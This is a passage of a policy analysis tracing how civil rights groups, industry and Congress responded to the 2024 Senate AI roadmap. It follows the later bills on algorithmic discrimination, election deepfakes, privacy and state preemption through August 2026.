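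Overton, who teaches at George Washington University, said the roadmap used "bias" only three times, twice in the appendix. This is right if the count includes "biased," which appears twice in the summary of the fourth forum. "Bias" itself appears once, in the sentence about what "some" are concerned about. Nik Marda of Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, correctly noted that "space debris" also gets three mentions. Overton also counted 28 uses of "innovation," which is about right, but roughly half of them are in headings or in the names of organizations, programs and bills.

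Counting words is a crude test because the senators also discussed discrimination in other terms, such as "antidiscrimination laws" and "representative data". Overton made a better argument about what was given up to reach agreement, comparing the roadmap to a reunion of Civil War veterans from both sides where nobody may mention segregation.

Rice was more favorable. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Congress Must Take Broader, Swift Action to Protect People and Communities* (2024), she applauded the senators for "an important first step" and was pleased that they acknowledged that "AI bias is real". Her reading is generous, because the senators attributed the concern to others. But she said the roadmap "kicks the can down the road", and wanted Congress to fund work on fairness and the enforcement of civil rights law along with innovation.

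UnidosUS's *Congress Must Take Decisive Action to Address AI Risks* is even more generous to the roadmap. The organization's policy director, Laura MacCleery, listed "disparate impact audits" among the areas where the roadmap showed agreement between the parties. The working group mentioned commercial auditing standards but did not recommend audits for disparate impact.

The groups that had signed the May 8 letter with the Leadership Conference reacted differently to the roadmap. In a statement that Miller and Hendrix also collected, Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge praised it for drawing attention to harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, but wanted a new expert agency to regulate digital platforms. In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*, Patrick Gaspard said that biased tools "must be banned, full stop". Robert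 Weissman of Public Citizen complained that the senators were leaving the work to committees, but noted that they treated privacy and eliminating racial bias as part of innovation. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, called the roadmap an "important start".

### The shadow report

A separate group of organizations rejected the whole process and later that month published a shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). Thirteen groups contributed, including AI Now, Color Of Change, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Accountable Tech. Others signed in support, including Access Now, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and academics such as the linguist Emily Bender. The Leadership Conference is on neither list, so the report's harsher claims are not the coalition's.

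The contributors said it would be "futile" to analyze the roadmap line by line. They listed eleven areas where Congress should pass enforceable laws and linked to 206 resources as evidence. On racial justice, they wanted affected communities to have power over whether and how AI is used, which goes further than the May 8 letter. They wanted companies to validate and test their AI systems, workers to have decision-making power over AI, and the law to limit data collection. They also covered immigration surveillance, monopolies, poverty and climate change, among other subjects.

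The contributors blamed industry influence for the roadmap. By their count, 41 percent of forum participants were affiliated with the tech industry, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $64 million on federal lobbying the year before. These figures are evidence that the companies had access and money, but not that either changed any particular sentence of the roadmap. The contributors also said the roadmap left out the environment entirely. That is slightly unfair, because the senators addressed data centers' energy use, though mainly out of concern for costs and competition with China.

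Kak and Myers West, whose institute contributed, said that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". The forums did take up time, and Schumer controlled what reached the Senate floor. But nobody can know whether the Senate would have passed an AI law in those months without the forums.

### The case for the roadmap

Schumer defended the roadmap by telling reporters that the group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. He told the Senate that "it's the committees that do the legislating". He hoped they would pass some bills by the end of the year. He called the roadmap balanced and described innovation as the "north star", but said that innovation had to include guardrails against harms such as bias and job loss. He said compromise with Republicans was necessary because "getting nothing done is a worse alternative".

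Industry groups were pleased with the roadmap. Victoria Espinel of the software trade group BSA welcomed the focus on innovation and the call for a privacy law. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations and said many matched the Chamber's own. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, liked the absence of a "one-size-fits-all federal agency". Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the roadmap would help the United States avoid Europe's mistakes, whereas Wiley had wanted the country to join Europe in setting standards. Omaar accepted that some problems might need new regulation, but thought guidelines and incentives could deal with many of them.

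Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, considered this praise a bad sign because it came from groups that "benefit the most from inaction". But some of it came from outside industry. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* called the roadmap "carefully balanced", and the AFL-CIO's president was also positive. Espinel had supported mandatory impact assessments in 2023, but the roadmap contains no such general requirement, so on this point the four senators asked for less than a major trade group had already accepted.

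Rumman Chowdhury gave the most useful defense of the roadmap. She had attended the first forum and was then a State Department science envoy, though she spoke for herself. She told Roll Call that the bipartisan group behind the roadmap was unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year. "It's not regulation, it's not legislation, it's a guidance document", she said, written for senators who mostly faced reelection. She was wrong that most senators faced reelection, since only about a third of Senate seats are on the ballot in an ordinary election year. But control of the Senate was at stake, and her general point is sound.

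It explains why the roadmap was not a bill, but it explains the wording less well. Guidance is not binding, so the senators could have written that biased AI harms people, as Schumer said in his speech, without imposing any requirements. Chowdhury herself thought they should have addressed criminal justice, apps that track women's health, and election disinformation. She also pointed to the harm that software for detecting Medicare and Medicaid fraud does to people with disabilities.

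Afterward, Schumer called the committee chairs together and urged them to send bills to the full Senate, including bills to "curb harmful bias", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*.

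## Bills on algorithmic discrimination after the roadmap

### The three election bills

The Senate Rules Committee approved three election bills on the morning of the roadmap's release, all sponsored by its chair, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. One, which would have given election offices a federal report on the risks of AI, passed 11–0, according to Feiner's *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI*. The other two passed 9–2. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Wiley had supported since 2023, would have banned fakes of federal candidates. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required a disclaimer on political ads that AI had substantially created or altered.

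On July 31, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the two disputed bills by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected to the ban on fakes. According to the Congressional Record (2024), she called it "overly broad" and said it would reach ads made with ordinary editing programs. Klobuchar, who had already told senators that the bill exempted parody, satire and news reports, replied that it was narrowly drafted and that Josh Hawley was its lead Republican sponsor. Fischer overstated the ban's reach, because it covered only materially deceptive content. But her worry about free speech had some basis, since that October a federal judge cited the First Amendment in blocking most of a California law against election deepfakes.

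The disclaimer bill failed the same day. In The Leadership Conference's *The Center for Civil Rights and Technology Applauds Klobuchar Efforts* (2024), K.J. Bagchi of the Center said the two bills were "by no means dead". None of the three bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Schumer had urged senators to pass the two disputed bills "without delay", and as majority leader he could have scheduled ordinary votes on them. Those votes would have taken floor time before an election and probably required 60 votes to succeed.

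### The privacy bill

The coalition had more influence over the American Privacy Rights Act, but only in helping to stop it. Early drafts would have banned the use of personal data to discriminate and required companies to assess their algorithms. On June 20, 2024, the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Democrat Frank Pallone, released a draft without those provisions. SIIA, a software industry trade group, said it was "pleased" that they had been removed.

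The Leadership Conference's media and telecommunications task force called the deletion "completely unacceptable". The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Removal of Civil Rights Protections in APRA* (2024) argued that people who lose an opportunity take little comfort in knowing they lost it privately. On June 25, the Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee, the American Civil Liberties Union and 53 other organizations asked the House Energy and Commerce Committee to restore the provisions or drop the bill. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024) complained that the sponsors had consulted nobody before making the cut.

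Two days later the committee canceled its session on the bill. The coalition announced this under the headline *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024), which gives the groups too much credit. House Republican leaders also opposed the bill, for their own reasons, and Pallone blamed the cancellation on their interference.

The bill made no further progress, so the coalition got neither the civil rights provisions nor the limits on data collection that Wiley had welcomed in the roadmap. Its position was still reasonable if the groups believed that Congress would pass only one big privacy law in a generation. In 2025 the Leadership Conference sent the same request to a new House working group on privacy, quoting the old letter.

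### The AI Civil Rights Act

On September 24, 2024, Senators Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, both Democrats, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024*, which was much closer to what the coalition wanted. It covers "consequential actions", meaning those likely to have a material effect on a person's access to important services or opportunities, or on their cost or terms. These include actions involving jobs, education, housing, utilities, health care, credit, insurance, policing and criminal justice, elections, and government benefits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could add others. The bill applies to a program even if it only helps a person decide, so an employer could not avoid the law by having a manager approve the program's rejections.

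The bill's central provision bans developers and deployers (the businesses that use the programs) from causing or contributing to a disparate impact. The invented employer from earlier, whose program passed 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 36 of 100 from group B, would have to show that the program was necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. It would still lose if another method could serve that interest with a smaller gap. The bill drops Title VII's requirement that applicants also show the employer refused to adopt the other method. A court would treat the program as a single practice unless the company proved that its parts could be separated, so applicants would not have to work out which part of a black box system had hurt them.

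Testing would begin before release:

1. The developer and the deployer each make a preliminary evaluation of whether harm is plausible. If they find that it is not, they send the FTC a record explaining why.
2. If harm is plausible, each hires an independent auditor, who can have no other financial interest in the company. The auditor examines matters such as the training data, testing across demographic groups, likely disparate impact and less harmful alternatives.
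3. After release, the deployer checks for harm every year and hires an auditor if it finds any. The developer reviews a summary of each full assessment.
4. The companies send full evaluations to the FTC within 30 days and publish summaries. The FTC later puts the evaluations in a public database, minus trade secrets and personal data.

The first step is the weakest, because a company decides for itself whether harm is plausible and so whether it needs an auditor. It has to give the FTC its reasons, but the FTC would receive a great many of these records. The bill allows the agency to hire up to 500 more people, which suggests that Markey expected a heavy workload.

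Companies would also have to consult affected communities before release and certify that a program was unlikely to cause harm or a disparate impact. Janet Murguía had asked for more than consultation, which does not let a community stop a project. Wiley had wanted people to be able to opt out and reach a human, and the bill leaves the FTC to decide when they could. It provides only for a study of whether companies should have to explain individual decisions.

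The FTC could treat violations of the bill as unfair or deceptive practices, and its authority would extend to banks and nonprofits, which it normally cannot police. State attorneys general could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of a company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with average annual revenue of $500 million, 4 percent is $20 million. Individuals could sue for three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. If all 64 rejected applicants from group B won, and a court counted one violation each, together they could receive $960,000 before punitive damages. Companies could not use arbitration clauses to keep such cases out of court.

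By November 2024, 80 civil rights organizations and AI experts had endorsed the bill, according to Markey's Senate speech *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It died without a vote when the Congress ended. In September 2024, Schumer had joined Markey in asking the White House budget office to require a civil rights office at every agency that uses AI for consequential decisions (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, *Senator Markey, Leader Schumer Call on Biden Administration to Protect Civil Rights*, 2024). The requirement would have covered the government's own AI, not private employers or landlords.

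Markey and Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act on December 2, 2025. The Leadership Conference endorsed it, and Wiley said that AI "can supercharge bias" when it discriminates. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2025) lists only Democrats as sponsors, and none of the four senators who wrote the roadmap is among them. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

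The new version, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), adds immigration status and marital status to the protected traits and exempts noncommercial research. It also defines a deployer as someone who uses a program "for a commercial act". A police department would probably not count as a deployer, although a company that sold it face recognition software would still have a developer's duties. This gap is significant for the Leadership Conference, whose president, Maya Wiley, had used policing as her main example of biased data.

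The most serious practical objection is cost. The 2024 text has no exemption for small businesses, so a landlord with a few apartments could need an auditor before using a tenant-screening program. The landlord could start from the developer's audit report but would still have to evaluate their own use of the program. Supporters have a better answer to the claim that people can sue after something goes wrong. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act* says people often do not know a program harmed them until it is too late.

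### The attempt to bar state AI laws

While Congress was not passing its own rules, 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI-related laws in 2025, according to figures that MeriTalk cites. On May 22, 2025, the House passed H.R. 1, a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems. The Senate Commerce Committee, under Republican Ted Cruz of Texas, then made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Supporters of the ban said companies could not comply with fifty different sets of rules.

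In a letter to senators dated June 12, the Leadership Conference and dozens of other groups listed state laws that the ban could undo. Colorado, Washington and Virginia required testing or accuracy standards for face recognition, and Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico required political ads to disclose their use of AI. The Colorado AI Act, a broad law on algorithmic discrimination, would also have become unenforceable. The groups even warned that the ban could "completely eliminate consumer privacy laws". That was probably an exaggeration, because the House text made an exception for general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

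Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered an amendment to remove the ban. The Leadership Conference told senators that it would count the vote in its ratings of them. In *Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote "YES" on Cantwell-Blackburn Amendment 2814*, Montoya-Boyer wrote for the Center that the ban amounted to "The Big Tech Protection Act". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

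The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Blackburn had briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version before abandoning it, and Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed. By December, Republicans were again considering a ban, in the annual defense bill, and the Center was running a petition against it. The final bill left out the ban. On December 11, President Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's by name. The threat of a federal lawsuit can discourage a legislature from passing a law, even though an order cannot cancel one.

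In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a narrower House draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state could probably still regulate how an employer uses a hiring program, but it is less clear whether the state could require the program's developer to test for bias. Civil rights groups wanted duties on both employers and developers.

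### Disparate impact after 2025

The roadmap relied mainly on existing civil rights law to deal with biased AI. Less than a year later, on April 23, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, the part of that law that matters most for software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose former chair had warned employers that current law covered AI, told staff that September to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for programs it funds.

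Trump argued that the theory pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits, and that this is itself unfair to individuals. An employer might well do that if a statistical gap were enough to lose a case, but the law lets employers defend a test as job-related.

The order did not repeal any statute, and rejected applicants can still sue employers under Title VII if they can find out how hiring software treated other applicants. The loss is greater in federally funded programs. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules for those programs, so when an agency stops enforcing them, nobody else can.

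In a July 2026 letter to a House Democratic commission on AI, The Leadership Conference (2026) and its allies asked for a law that would apply disparate-impact liability to developers and deployers. They argued that requiring proof of intent would reward companies for not knowing what their systems do. This is their best argument, because a company that never tests for bias can truthfully say it did not know its system was biased.

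The letter is also much more specific than the coalition's May 2024 letter to Schumer. The groups wanted independent audits in seven areas, enforcement by the FTC and state attorneys general, a right for individuals to sue, and no override of state laws. But they wrote to members of the House minority, who could not bring a bill to the floor.

### The August 2026 markup

On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills on children's online safety by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Three concerned AI. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent before teenagers open chatbot accounts, the Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot advertising to minors, and a third would order a study of AI toys. The fourth bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would regulate platforms that minors use.

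The Center and seven other groups called the session a "missed opportunity" in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*. They welcomed the privacy protections for people under 18 but objected that adults got none and that no bill dealt with discrimination. They accused Cruz and other members of "blatantly ignoring" their constituents, citing a poll by the Center. In that poll, 75 percent of people wanted companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that it does not discriminate, as did 81 percent of those who expected AI to help them. An advocacy group's poll that mentions no cost for a rule probably overestimates support, but with a majority this large, most people would likely still favor the rule if asked a tougher question.

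Cruz had called the session to deal with children's safety, so the bills predictably did not cover hiring. The groups objected to the committee's choice of what to take up. Markey sponsored both the Youth AI Privacy Act and the AI Civil Rights Act, but only the first got a vote. The committee removed individuals' right to sue even from that bill, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The coalition wanted the same right for victims of algorithmic discrimination, and it could not count on the committee to support it after removing it from a bill protecting children.

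The four bills still needed votes in the full Senate, and Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, called their prospects in the House uncertain. By mid-September more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, cautioned that regulation might not come quickly. The AI Civil Rights Act will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.
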